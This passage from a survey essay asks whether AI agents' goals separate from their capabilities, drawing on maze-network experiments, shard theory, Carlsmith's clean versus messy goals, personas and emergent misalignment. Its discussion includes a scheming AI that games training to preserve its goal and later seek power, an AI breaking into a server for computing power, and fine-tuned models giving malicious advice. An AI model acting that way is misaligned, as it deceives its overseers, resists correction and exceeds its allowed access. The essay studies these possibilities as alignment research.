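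The critic may not have a goal. It predicts reward, and in training the reward was always beside the wall, so its high estimates there may just be wrong predictions. Either way, "the agent's goal" is ambiguous unless we specify which part of the system we mean and whether it is still learning.

### Editing a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on the maze with cheese. In training, network 1 always found the cheese in the top right corner, network 2 found it somewhere in the 2-by-2 block of squares at that corner, and so on. The networks tended to go to the corner unless their block was quite large.

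In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied a network with 3.5 million parameters ("network 5") that moves a mouse through a maze. When the cheese is outside the region where it appeared in training, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

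The network processes a picture of the maze in layers, and each layer has many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, each corresponding to one region of the picture. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. They edited these channels without retraining the network, either by writing in new numbers or by combining numbers from different runs. For example, they could subtract the difference the cheese made to the network's activations, and in some mazes the mouse then ignored the cheese.

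In a blog post of the same title, the researchers report that they could attract the mouse to a nearby spot by changing one number out of tens of thousands. This worked reliably for spots in the upper right of the maze and less reliably for others. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and it was harder to redirect to spots farther from its path to the top right corner. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report in a summary of the paper that editing all of the cheese channels worked better than editing just one.

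When an edit worked, the mouse must still have been able to navigate, because it had to find a route to the new spot. Failed edits are harder to interpret. A mouse that walks straight to the corner has kept its skill and its old target, while one that gets stuck halfway may have lost some of its skill. The rate of successful redirection doesn't distinguish these cases.

It is also unclear whether the edits changed a goal or a belief. Since the channels track the location of the cheese, changing a number in one of them might give the network a false belief about where the cheese is. The network would then navigate competently to the wrong place while still pursuing the cheese. The experiment is good evidence that the network represents where to go separately from how to get there, but weaker evidence that it separates its goals from its capabilities, because where it tries to go depends on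 both a goal and a belief.

A later project, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extended this work to mazes with several targets. The network marked regions of interest with strongly negative activations, which became much more positive as the agent collected things. It did not develop a specialized channel for each kind of target. The activations seem to represent where to go next more than what the agent values.

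### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goal from how it was trained, whereas the experiments so far explain the goal after the fact. They trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes, each containing a goal object with a color and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it, up to a limit of 200 steps. The agents trained on one goal for three million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for three million more. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

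Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects. They used 24 objects, including some with shapes that no agent had encountered in training, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. They counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it ran out of time.

They wanted to know whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object. In their model, the probability that an agent chooses A over B is

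1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties in which the two objects' shares were less than 10 percentage points apart.

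Brown and Young point out that training did not require consistent choices. An agent with a stable goal would choose consistently, but so would an agent with a much simpler mechanism. If a network responds to each object according to how closely that object resembles the training goal, and moves toward the object that produces the strongest response, its choices will automatically fit a set of scores.

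An object's shape usually affected the agents' choices more than its color did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the wall color, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds, and Langosco and colleagues' mouse chose the yellow gem over the line. Which feature matters more seems to depend on the particular shapes and colors.

Goals from early in training also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had received no reward for them for three million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that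 had trained only on the red cross.

### How the prediction works

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that has ten hidden variables for each agent. A table that is the same for every agent converts these into a value for each of four colors and six shapes, and an object's value v is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. If objects a and b are both in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

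e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model simulates each stage of training by adjusting the hidden variables, step by step, to make the agent more likely to reach the training goal. Another term, weighted by a number τ, discourages complete certainty. Without distractors, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The best fit for τ was about 0.70, so the goal's value stops rising at about 1.43. At that value, the agent reaches a goal without distractors about 81% of the time.

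A simplified calculation shows why early goals persist. Suppose that all values start at zero and that training on one feature has no effect on others. Each stage of training then divides the increase in value between the goal's color and shape in proportion to how fast agents learn about each. In Brown and Young's fitted model, these speeds are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The resulting values are:

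| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.80 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 0.63, and about two thirds of this goes to crosses. The second stage doesn't change the value of diamonds. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, which they call blocking. An animal that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a sound later added to the light. Brown and Young based their model partly on a theory of this kind of learning.

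The full model uses only 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the more popular object in about 88% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, and its overall error was almost as low for agents that Brown and Young left out of the fitting. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than any of the alternatives did. A version that considered only the last stage did much worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. The order therefore explains little of the variation overall, although it clearly matters when two goals share a feature.

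This is the best evidence so far that researchers can predict what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar situations. However, Brown and Young tested only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They also trained only one agent for each combination of goals and distractors, although the large number of similar combinations partly makes up for this.

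### When an agent reaches neither object

Brown and Young did not measure competence separately from preference. Their model treats reaching neither object as a third option with a value of zero, so it counts every failure as a lack of interest. But an agent might run out of time because neither object attracts it, because it can't find a way around the walls, or because an unfamiliar object interferes with how it perceives the maze. These differences matter because the agents typically did not pursue most of the objects.

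Brown and Young also scored their model on relative preferences alone, ignoring the runs in which the agent reached neither object. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 79%. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because an agent that reaches one object three times in 100 mazes and the other once appears to have a 75% to 25% preference. But the model's advantage over random guessing also shrank. On the measure Brown and Young used for fitting, its error was 58% lower than that of random guessing when they included the runs that reached neither object, and 47% lower when they did not. Part of the model's success therefore comes from predicting when an agent will reach neither object, which could depend on skill as well as preference.

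The agents had learned to navigate mazes like these, so the walls alone probably weren't the main difficulty. Researchers could test whether unfamiliar objects disrupted navigation by looking at the pairs that included an agent's own training goal. If the agent reached its goal as often with an unfamiliar object nearby as without one, the object had not disrupted its navigation. Brown and Young have released their data, so someone could check this without training new agents.

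Perception causes a similar problem. In the fitted model, training on diamonds also raises the value of circles, which no agent had seen in training. Each square of the maze is only 16 pixels wide, so the two shapes look fairly similar. An agent that heads for a circle might have a goal that includes circles, or it might be unable to tell a circle from a diamond.

### Aiming for places that can't be reached

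Some agents plan by imagining a target and trying to reach it. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the target is impossible. In one of their games, an agent has to cross a field with pools of lava, collect a sword and a shield, and defeat a monster. The agent can't put down either item after picking it up.

About 3% of the targets one agent imagined were situations that could never occur in the game, and about 5% were situations it could no longer reach, such as not having a sword it was already carrying. If the agent wrongly expects to reach such a target, it can greatly overrate a plan that includes it.

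Agents usually learn about distances from targets they have actually reached, so they get little practice at recognizing impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that learns how many steps away each target is. After each step, it sets its estimate for the previous position to one more than its estimate for the new position. The distance is zero when the agent arrives, and infinite if the game ends first. Half of the evaluator's training examples used targets from the same run of the game, a quarter used targets from other runs, and a quarter used targets the agent had generated, including impossible ones.

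The agents trained on 50 versions of the game and were tested on new versions, some with more lava and some with less. Agents with the evaluator chose impossible targets less often and won more often, on average over 20 training runs.

In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that agents' errors about what they can reach cause both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization. An agent that misjudges whether it can reach a place is less competent, and it will also favor bad targets, which it may pursue skillfully. The argument is plausible, but the experiments measured how often agents chose impossible targets and how often they won, without measuring the two kinds of failure separately.

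Whether the agent had the wrong goal depends on whether we mean its final goal or its intermediate target. It was trying to defeat the monster throughout, and only the intermediate target was wrong. Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. By that standard, the agent failed in capability rather than in its goal. But someone who watched it walk steadily toward a useless spot, without knowing how it planned, could reasonably conclude that it had the wrong goal.

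### How the split does on the four tests

The edits to the maze network provide some evidence that a capability can survive a change of goal, since the mouse could still navigate when its target moved. Brown and Young's second stage of training provides more, because it changed the reward and therefore what the agents pursued. In the examples they show, an agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed and then recovered rapidly, which suggests that the agent reused its ability to navigate. In some cases the reward did not drop at all, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal. But none of these researchers tried the opposite, impairing an agent's navigation and checking whether it still preferred the same objects.

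None of these experiments changed both a goal and a skill in the same agent and compared the result with a prediction. Brown and Young came close when they used agents with one stage of training to predict agents with two, but both stages changed the goal.

Separating goals from capabilities works best for predicting behavior in new environments. Langosco and colleagues considered two explanations of the CoinRun agent's behavior: it was moving right, or it was moving toward the wall. A test with a wall the agent could pass through clearly favored the first. Brown and Young's predictions covered far more cases. However, these predictions were about where agents would go, not which changes would affect only their skill.

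The remaining test is to compare the split between goals and capabilities with equally complex alternatives, and this has hardly been done. Apart from random guessing, all the alternatives that Brown and Young fitted to their agents also assign values to objects, and none describes an agent as a collection of habits. Mini and colleagues' mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and a collection of habits might describe it at least as well as the split does.

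Brown and Young's mazes would be good for testing how skill affects preference. Suppose an agent reaches a cross in 60 of 100 mazes, a ring in 20 and neither in 20. If researchers add walls and the agent only becomes worse at navigating, the cross and ring counts should fall by about the same proportion, perhaps to 30 and 10. If the agent starts reaching the ring more often than the cross, the harder mazes have changed its preference as well as its success rate.

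## Contextual heuristics in which values and skills are not separate

The main alternative to the goal-capability split is to model an agent as a collection of contextual heuristics. Each heuristic is a learned tendency that is active only in some situations and combines an aim with the skill needed to pursue it. The mouse in the maze experiments, for example, might have one heuristic for going to the cheese and another for going to the corner. If this model is right, a developer may be unable to change what an agent pursues without also changing what it can do.

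### How shard theory describes learning

The best-known version is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates it with an example. Someone decides to spend time with a friend and tells a joke, and the friend smiles. The smile is rewarding, so the person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. After many such events, the person has a tendency, which Pope and Turner call a shard, that favors friendship and becomes active in similar situations.

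*Shard Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, applies the idea to artificial networks too, where a shard is a computation that steers behavior in certain contexts. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits that produce it, so it is more likely to activate on similar inputs.

Contextual heuristics lack the split between goals and capabilities found in an agent that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent has probabilities for what it expects and separate utilities for what it wants, so a developer could replace the utilities without changing the probabilities.

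Suppose instead that an agent has contextual heuristics and, in situation s, takes whichever action a has the highest score, where

score(a) = Σ gᵢ(s) × bᵢ(s, a), summed over heuristics i.

Here gᵢ(s) is heuristic i's level of activation, from 0 to 1, and bᵢ(s, a) is how strongly it favors or opposes action a. The formula has no separate term for what the agent wants. For example, a heuristic for catching balls favors exactly the arm movements that catch them, so bᵢ contains both the aim and the skill.

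Pope and Turner's version is less extreme than this formula. A shard for juice favors plans that the person expects to lead to juice, based on a model of the world that the other shards also use. Someone with such shards would have many local goals but one shared body of knowledge. An agent can therefore depart from the simple split by having goals that vary with the context or skills that are tied to particular goals.

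### Three habits and a dishwasher

Suppose a household robot earned a reward in training whenever a cup ended up in a dishwasher, and that it learned three heuristics:

- If there is a cup at table height, grip it and lift it.
- If it is holding a cup and there is no dishwasher nearby, carry the cup to the kitchen.
- If it is holding a cup in front of an open dishwasher, put the cup in the rack.

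An observer who watches the robot clear tables in 50 homes will probably conclude that its goal is to get cups into the dishwasher. From this, the observer can predict what the robot will do with new tables and floor plans, and even that it will fetch a cup again if someone takes it out and puts it back on the table.

In all 50 homes, the dishwasher stood on the floor and its racks were well below table height. The next home has a small dishwasher on the kitchen counter. The robot puts a cup in the rack. The cup is now at table height, so the robot lifts it out. The robot is then holding a cup in front of an open dishwasher, so it puts the cup back, and it repeats this until someone stops it.

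The three heuristics predict this loop, but the goal that the observer inferred does not. A goal of emptying dishwashers doesn't predict it either, since a robot with that goal would never load one. Nor does it explain the loop to say that the robot mistakes the rack for a table, because the robot treats the same rack as a dishwasher every time it loads the cup. The loop is also hard to classify as goal or capability misgeneralization, because each movement is skillful but together they achieve nothing.

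### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* describes the two models as ends of a spectrum. A cleanly goal-directed AI has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its model of the world and its ability to reason about means. If training changes the goal in the slot, the same engine immediately serves the new one. In a messy AI, goal-directed behavior emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or capabilities. Carlsmith says the distinction isn't fully clear to him, partly because even a clean system consists of small computations that don't pursue anything by themselves.

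He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can often do an unfamiliar task fairly well after someone describes it to them, which suggests a general ability to reason toward whatever goal they are given. But they also grab cookies they didn't want until they walked past the jar. Specialized habits can be very effective. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail badly in cryptocurrency markets.

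To show how values and capabilities can mix, Carlsmith imagines two equally able men who work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals more gently and be distracted by horror.

The goal-capability split can also explain this example, which makes it weaker evidence that Bob's values and skills are mixed. He has two goals, earning money and sparing animals, and they conflict at work. The evidence would be stronger if losing his compassion also made him worse at something else, such as noticing when an animal was ill. Carlsmith also acknowledges that many people perform well at jobs they do only as a means to something else, including spies who work for governments they despise.

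### Stacking bricks for a million years

The difference between clean and messy goals affects an argument about scheming AIs, which perform well in training to gain power later. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips and tries to earn as much reward as possible because it expects training to change this goal otherwise. Under what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, its goal will then stop changing. The AI is already aiming at reward, so a different goal could not make it aim any better, and training will improve only the engine it uses to pursue its goal.

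Carlsmith tests this with a story about an altruist who has no interest in bricks. A trillionaire offers to pay him billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years with a machine connected to his brain. The machine adjusts his neurons to make whatever he just did more likely when he stacks better than expected, and less likely when he stacks worse. If the crystallization hypothesis applied to him, he could protect his altruism by stacking as well as possible, and then give the money away.

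Carlsmith thinks the man would probably come to love the details of good stacking and feel revulsion at badly placed bricks. These feelings would make him notice small errors, so they would be part of both his skill and his values. A machine that strengthens whatever improves his stacking would strengthen both. The crystallization hypothesis is therefore much less plausible for a messy agent than for a clean one.

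A weaker version could still be true. An animal rights activist who spent decades on a factory farm under the same conditions might become callous toward the animals around him but still donate the money. Carlsmith is unsure how large such changes would be, but he expects them to be larger if training keeps rewarding every small gain in performance and smaller if it allows some inefficiency.

Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that an AI's goal might drift during training even if it is separate from the AI's capabilities. An AI whose goal is to make staples has the same reason to earn reward as one whose goal is to make paperclips. Both would behave identically in training and get the same reward, so reward would not stop training from turning one into the other.

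The brick story is a thought experiment about a human brain, so it is more useful for exposing an assumption than for predicting what training does to a network. It also doesn't imply that messy agents are safe, since, as Carlsmith notes, humans are messy and still seek power. But a tiny change to a messy AI's goal is less likely to turn it into a capable schemer, because training might also have to change many of its habits and patterns of attention.

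### Could goals be only patterns of behavior?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply to the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior. They object that similar reasoning would imply that trained networks should fail on new examples, since far more of the functions that fit the training data do badly on new examples than do well. In practice, trained networks usually do well on them.

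They then argue against what they call goal realism, the view that an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behavior and explains it. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many contextual heuristics and that talk about its goals is just a way to classify the resulting behavior. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument for readers who still thought that counting goals could be valid if goals were fundamental, so the case against counting doesn't depend on it.

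One of their arguments is that a separate goal slot is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible agent has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal requires it, and has to give up shortcuts that work for only one goal. A network trained for one task can discard that information and use those shortcuts. This seems right for narrow tasks, but the inefficiency is easier to justify in a system that has to serve thousands of different requests.

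Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit internal objective might be a poor guide to what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N were enormous, the planner would choose plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than cunning schemes to avoid lawsuits.

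The example shows that one component's objective need not be the goal of the whole system, but the system it describes still has separable parts. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that predicted how well patients would recover, the same language model would still propose plans, and the system would choose different ones. Although Belrose and Pope expect real internal objectives to be less tidy than this, the planner in the example is close to having a goal slot.

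A common reply to goal reductionism is that goals could reduce to something other than behavior. A reductionist can identify them with a mechanism inside the system, such as a representation of an outcome that the system uses to choose its actions. People seem to have goals of this kind. For example, a woman may buy a ticket to New York because she has the trip in mind and knows that she needs a ticket.

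Belrose and Pope anticipate this reply in a footnote. They argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would also change in some possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behavior is more basic than the goal. But two diseases might always give different results on some possible medical test without the results being more basic than the diseases. Belrose and Pope add that a goal change that didn't affect behavior in any situation would have no practical consequences. However, such a change could still affect how the agent responds to retraining.

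Critics also reply that training a whole network at once doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts. Evolution selected whole organisms, yet they have separate organs such as hearts and livers. Anyone who identifies goals with internal mechanisms still has to say which mechanisms count. Rajcic and Søgaard call this a demarcation problem. It is a serious problem, but a researcher can partly avoid it by changing a particular mechanism and observing the effect.

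Belrose and Pope's final argument concerns a frog that snaps at flies. Fodor asked whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since either aim would feed it equally well. Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer, and that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is reasonable while the frog stays in its pond. But if someone moves it to a place full of floating black seeds, we can't predict what it will snap at from its record of catching flies. They accept that how different learned patterns influence behavior in unfamiliar situations is a major open question.

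### Why a single goal might emerge

Some researchers expect capable agents to develop an overarching goal even if they begin with local heuristics. One reason is that heuristics conflict. An agent with 100 heuristics has 4,950 pairs that could favor different actions. The agent can always reach a decision by adding up the heuristics' scores, but training makes those decisions good only for conflicts like those it has already met. An agent that predicts outcomes and scores them on one scale can also handle new conflicts. The household robot, for example, could predict that lifting the cup would leave one fewer cup in the dishwasher.

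Heuristics would still be useful, because a good habit is faster than explicit reasoning. Carlsmith expects that pressure to adapt to many environments favors explicit reasoning, while pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of environments favors local heuristics. An agent under both pressures might use habits for routine work and consult an explicit goal when something unusual happens. If developers changed that goal, the agent's behavior would change first in unusual situations, while its old habits continued in routine work.

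In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and the forum user mattmacdermott debate how far this process would go. They agree that an AI that can complete a six-month research project must be able to set objectives and revise its plans. Gillen argues that such an AI would have long-term goals that stay the same across contexts. Mattmacdermott thinks it might pursue goals capably while the context determines which ones, if any.

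Their main example is an AI that needs more computing power for its research and could get it by breaking into a server. Mattmacdermott argues that the AI might know how to do this without ever considering it as a plan, because an AI can know things that it doesn't use when planning. It might search many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. Gillen answers that research constantly requires an AI to notice what it lacks and look for ways to get it. He claims that any truly new project would include more than ten steps that differ more from the AI's training than the server plan does, so an AI that could manage those steps would probably also think of breaking into the server.

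Mattmacdermott had no refutation of this, but he pointed out that a language model's access to its knowledge can depend on the context. For example, a model may name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given only her name. Gillen replied that an AI could still apply general strategies for finding missing information, even if some facts were harder to retrieve.

They also discuss an AI that training has pushed toward one style of research. Mattmacdermott expects this to change which ideas occur to the AI, without giving it a goal of working in that style. Gillen thinks that after six months of work the AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and deliberately correct this. He thinks the habit would survive only if the style had become one of its goals, so he expects reflection to remove habits that get in the way of an agent's goals. They published the dialogue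 unfinished, before discussing reflection in detail.

Gillen's argument is fairly convincing about new obstacles, because an AI can't rely on memorized solutions to problems nobody has solved. It is less convincing about how many goals the AI will have, since the same planning ability could serve different goals in different contexts. It also doesn't show that a developer could edit the goal separately from the AI's skills. Gillen says he imagines realistic agents as a "hacky mess" that gets things done anyway, and such an agent could pursue one goal everywhere even if its goal and skills were not separate.

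*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why it matters whether an AI that cheats on its training tasks is seeking reward for its own sake or has a kludge of narrower motives that happened to earn reward. Both would cheat in the same way during training. After deployment, a capable reward-seeker might find new ways to get reward, while the AI with the kludge would be less likely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. The post adds that reflection might turn out to be the main influence on what AIs pursue, and that their motives may keep changing after deployment.

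### Where the models make different predictions

Researchers could distinguish these models by retraining the household robot. Suppose they now reward it for putting cups on a shelf, but only in kitchens, and then test it throughout the house. They could also damage the grip it uses for cups and see whether it can still pick up toys of the same size and shape. The models make roughly these predictions:

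| Test | One goal, shared skills | Local goals, shared skills | Heuristics with built-in skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the shelf in kitchens only | Uses the shelf for cups from every room | Uses the shelf only in kitchens and similar places | Uses the shelf only in kitchens, after relearning some movements |
| Block the usual route to the dishwasher | Finds another route | Finds another route, unless the obstacle activates a different goal | Gets stuck or starts doing something else |
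| Damage the grip used for cups | Also drops toys | Also drops toys | Still picks up toys |
| Offer the same choice in different rooms | Chooses the same way | May choose differently | May choose differently |

A defender of the single goal could explain any local change by adding conditions to the goal, for example that the robot aims to put cups on the shelf in kitchens and in the dishwasher elsewhere. The comparison is therefore fair only if the rival models are equally complex.

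The maze network experiments fit the middle column best. The mouse's target depended on the maze, but the mouse could often still navigate when researchers redirected it, so its navigation skill seems to have served more than one target. This is closer to shard theory with a shared world model than to a robot with three self-contained habits.

There may also be stages between local goals and a single overarching goal. *From personas to intentions*, a proposal for studying the motives of language models, leaves open whether the important components are active in only some contexts or in all of them. It suggests looking for a hierarchy among a model's tendencies, for example whether avoiding harm overrides being helpful, and predicting where one gives way to the other. A model with a stable order of priorities could resolve many conflicts consistently even without an overarching goal.

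Researchers could also test the argument for convergence by training several robots, some on a wider variety of homes and tasks than others, and then rewarding each one for using the shelf, but only in kitchens. If variety pushes agents toward a single goal, the robots with the most varied training should be the most likely to use the shelf for cups from other rooms. If the change is equally local in all of them, greater variety has improved their skills without unifying their goals.

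## Simulators and personas as a different division of language models

Shard theory divides an agent into many local tendencies. Researchers who study language models often divide them instead into a simulator, which can continue text by many kinds of writer, and a persona, the character whose words the simulator is producing at the moment. On this view, asking for the goal of a language model may be like asking for the goal of a novel, whose characters have goals that can conflict.

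### From text prediction to the Assistant

A base model learns to predict text, and the people who wrote most of that text had beliefs and aims. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) traces the simulator picture to the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022 and to Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. In this picture, a base model averages over the characters who might be writing:

P(next text | text so far) = Σ P(character | text so far) × P(next text | character, text so far), summed over characters.

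Suppose a model has to write the next move in a chess player's notes, and the text so far fits a grandmaster and a beginner equally well. If the grandmaster would find the best move 90% of the time and the beginner 20%, the model should write the best move 55% of the time. If the notes then mention that the writer is a grandmaster, the figure should rise to about 90%, even though the network hasn't changed.

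Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this picture to chatbots after post-training. They distinguish the character who answers users, which they call "the Assistant", from the network that produces its words. They propose that the network learns a distribution over characters in pre-training, and that post-training updates this distribution, with each example serving as evidence about the Assistant. If developers train the network on a particular answer to a question, characters who would have given that answer become more likely. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further. To predict what a chatbot will do, they recommend asking what the Assistant would do.

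They claim no originality for the idea, and they qualify it heavily. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a software tool. The Assistant may vary between contexts, the network may portray it badly, and the chatbot may sometimes drop the character. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the idea harder to refute.

### Where goals and capabilities fall

In the persona selection model, goals belong mainly to the character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B with fifteen persona descriptions and with none. It fitted a separate set of utilities over the same 500 tasks for each of the 16 conditions, and used these to pick out personas whose preferences differed measurably from the default Assistant's. The weights were the same throughout, so anyone who asks what Gemma prefers has to specify the persona.

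A character cannot play better chess than the network can compute, but it can play worse. For example, a strong network can simulate a beginner who tries hard to win and loses every game. The beginner has the goal of winning, but only the network has the skill to do it, and it does not share that goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal did not allow for such a beginner.

A mistake can therefore come from either the persona or the network simulating it. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues think that chatbots probably miscounted the letter R in "strawberry" because the network itself couldn't count the letters. A developer could correct the first kind of mistake by changing the persona, but correcting the second requires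 a more capable network.

A change of persona can also look like a loss of knowledge. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. On a geography test, that answer would count as a capability failure. If the persona selection model is right, the network still has the correct number but gives the old one because it is simulating a nineteenth-century character.

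*R²A* (2026) expresses the division as a formula. Let x be the task, p a description of the desired persona, z the persona the model actually adopts and τ the resulting behavior. Written as a sum, the model's policy is

π(τ | x, p) = Σ q(z | x, p) × P(τ | x, z), summed over personas z.

The first factor is persona selection and the second is persona realization. Neither corresponds to a goal or a capability, because selecting an expert persona can improve performance, and poor realization can make an honest character give false answers. *R²A* treats the formula as a functional decomposition that does not require two separate modules.

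Like the division into planner and reward, the division into simulator and personas can be hard to recover from behavior. A model that finds the best chess move 55% of the time might be mixing a grandmaster with a beginner or portraying one mediocre player. Longer samples help because, if each character's moves are independent, the mixture finds the best move twice in a row 42.5% of the time and the mediocre player only about 30%. But an observer could still explain the longer runs by a single player who has good days and bad days.

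### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming or controlling people.

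Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each one eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the models on secure code in the same way. The average scores were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
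|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every score much more than fine-tuning on secure code did, although the secure code also did some damage to the two Qwen models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues ran another control, in which the training data presented the insecure code as educational, and found no broad effect. The security holes alone therefore don't explain the spread.

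In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on bad advice has a similar effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same areas had no such effect.

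Misalignment also spread when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they infer that the network may already have represented something like general malice, which the reward only had to bring out. The model's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

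### What kind of character would write this?

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as an inference about what kind of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training a model on such code makes it more likely to simulate an Assistant with these traits, who behaves badly in other ways too.

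One reader of their post objected that they could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory would also have seemed confirmed if the models had stayed benign. One author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them gave everyone full access to a file for no apparent reason.

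Suppose, for simplicity, that careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 100 to 1, but that a malicious programmer is three times as likely to produce any given example. After one example, the odds are 100 to 3 in favor of carelessness. After five, they are 100 to 243, and malice is the more likely explanation. If the two were equally likely to produce each example, the odds would stay at 100 to 1 regardless of the number of examples. The prediction therefore depends on how malicious the examples look, which researchers would ideally measure before training.

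The calculation also shows that fine-tuning isn't literally this kind of inference. If it were, the odds would be overwhelming after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o still scored 67.7 on average. The network may update only part of the way, or it may have learned a character who is malicious only some of the time.

The goal-capability split can also explain these results. Perhaps fine-tuning replaced the goal of helping users with the goal of harming them, and left the model's skills unchanged. This would explain why the same model writes insecure code and gives dangerous advice. It also fits a control in which Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test in any of their four models.

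Other results fit this explanation less well. No obvious goal connects using archaic bird names with saying that the United States has 38 states, but a nineteenth-century writer would do both. The misaligned models can also be oddly theatrical, recommending a bank robbery as a cartoon villain might. An agent that wanted to harm people would do better to give subtly bad advice.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since a new character can bring a new goal. They differ on whether developers can change the goal alone. If goals are tied to characters, training meant to change one goal may also change the Assistant's tone, apparent knowledge and opinions, even where these changes don't serve the new goal.

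### The same answers with a different prompt

If training examples work as evidence about a character, developers should be able to change an example's effect by changing what it implies about that character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for bullying, which encourages more bullying if the bullying was real, but encourages acting if the child was playing a bully in a school play.

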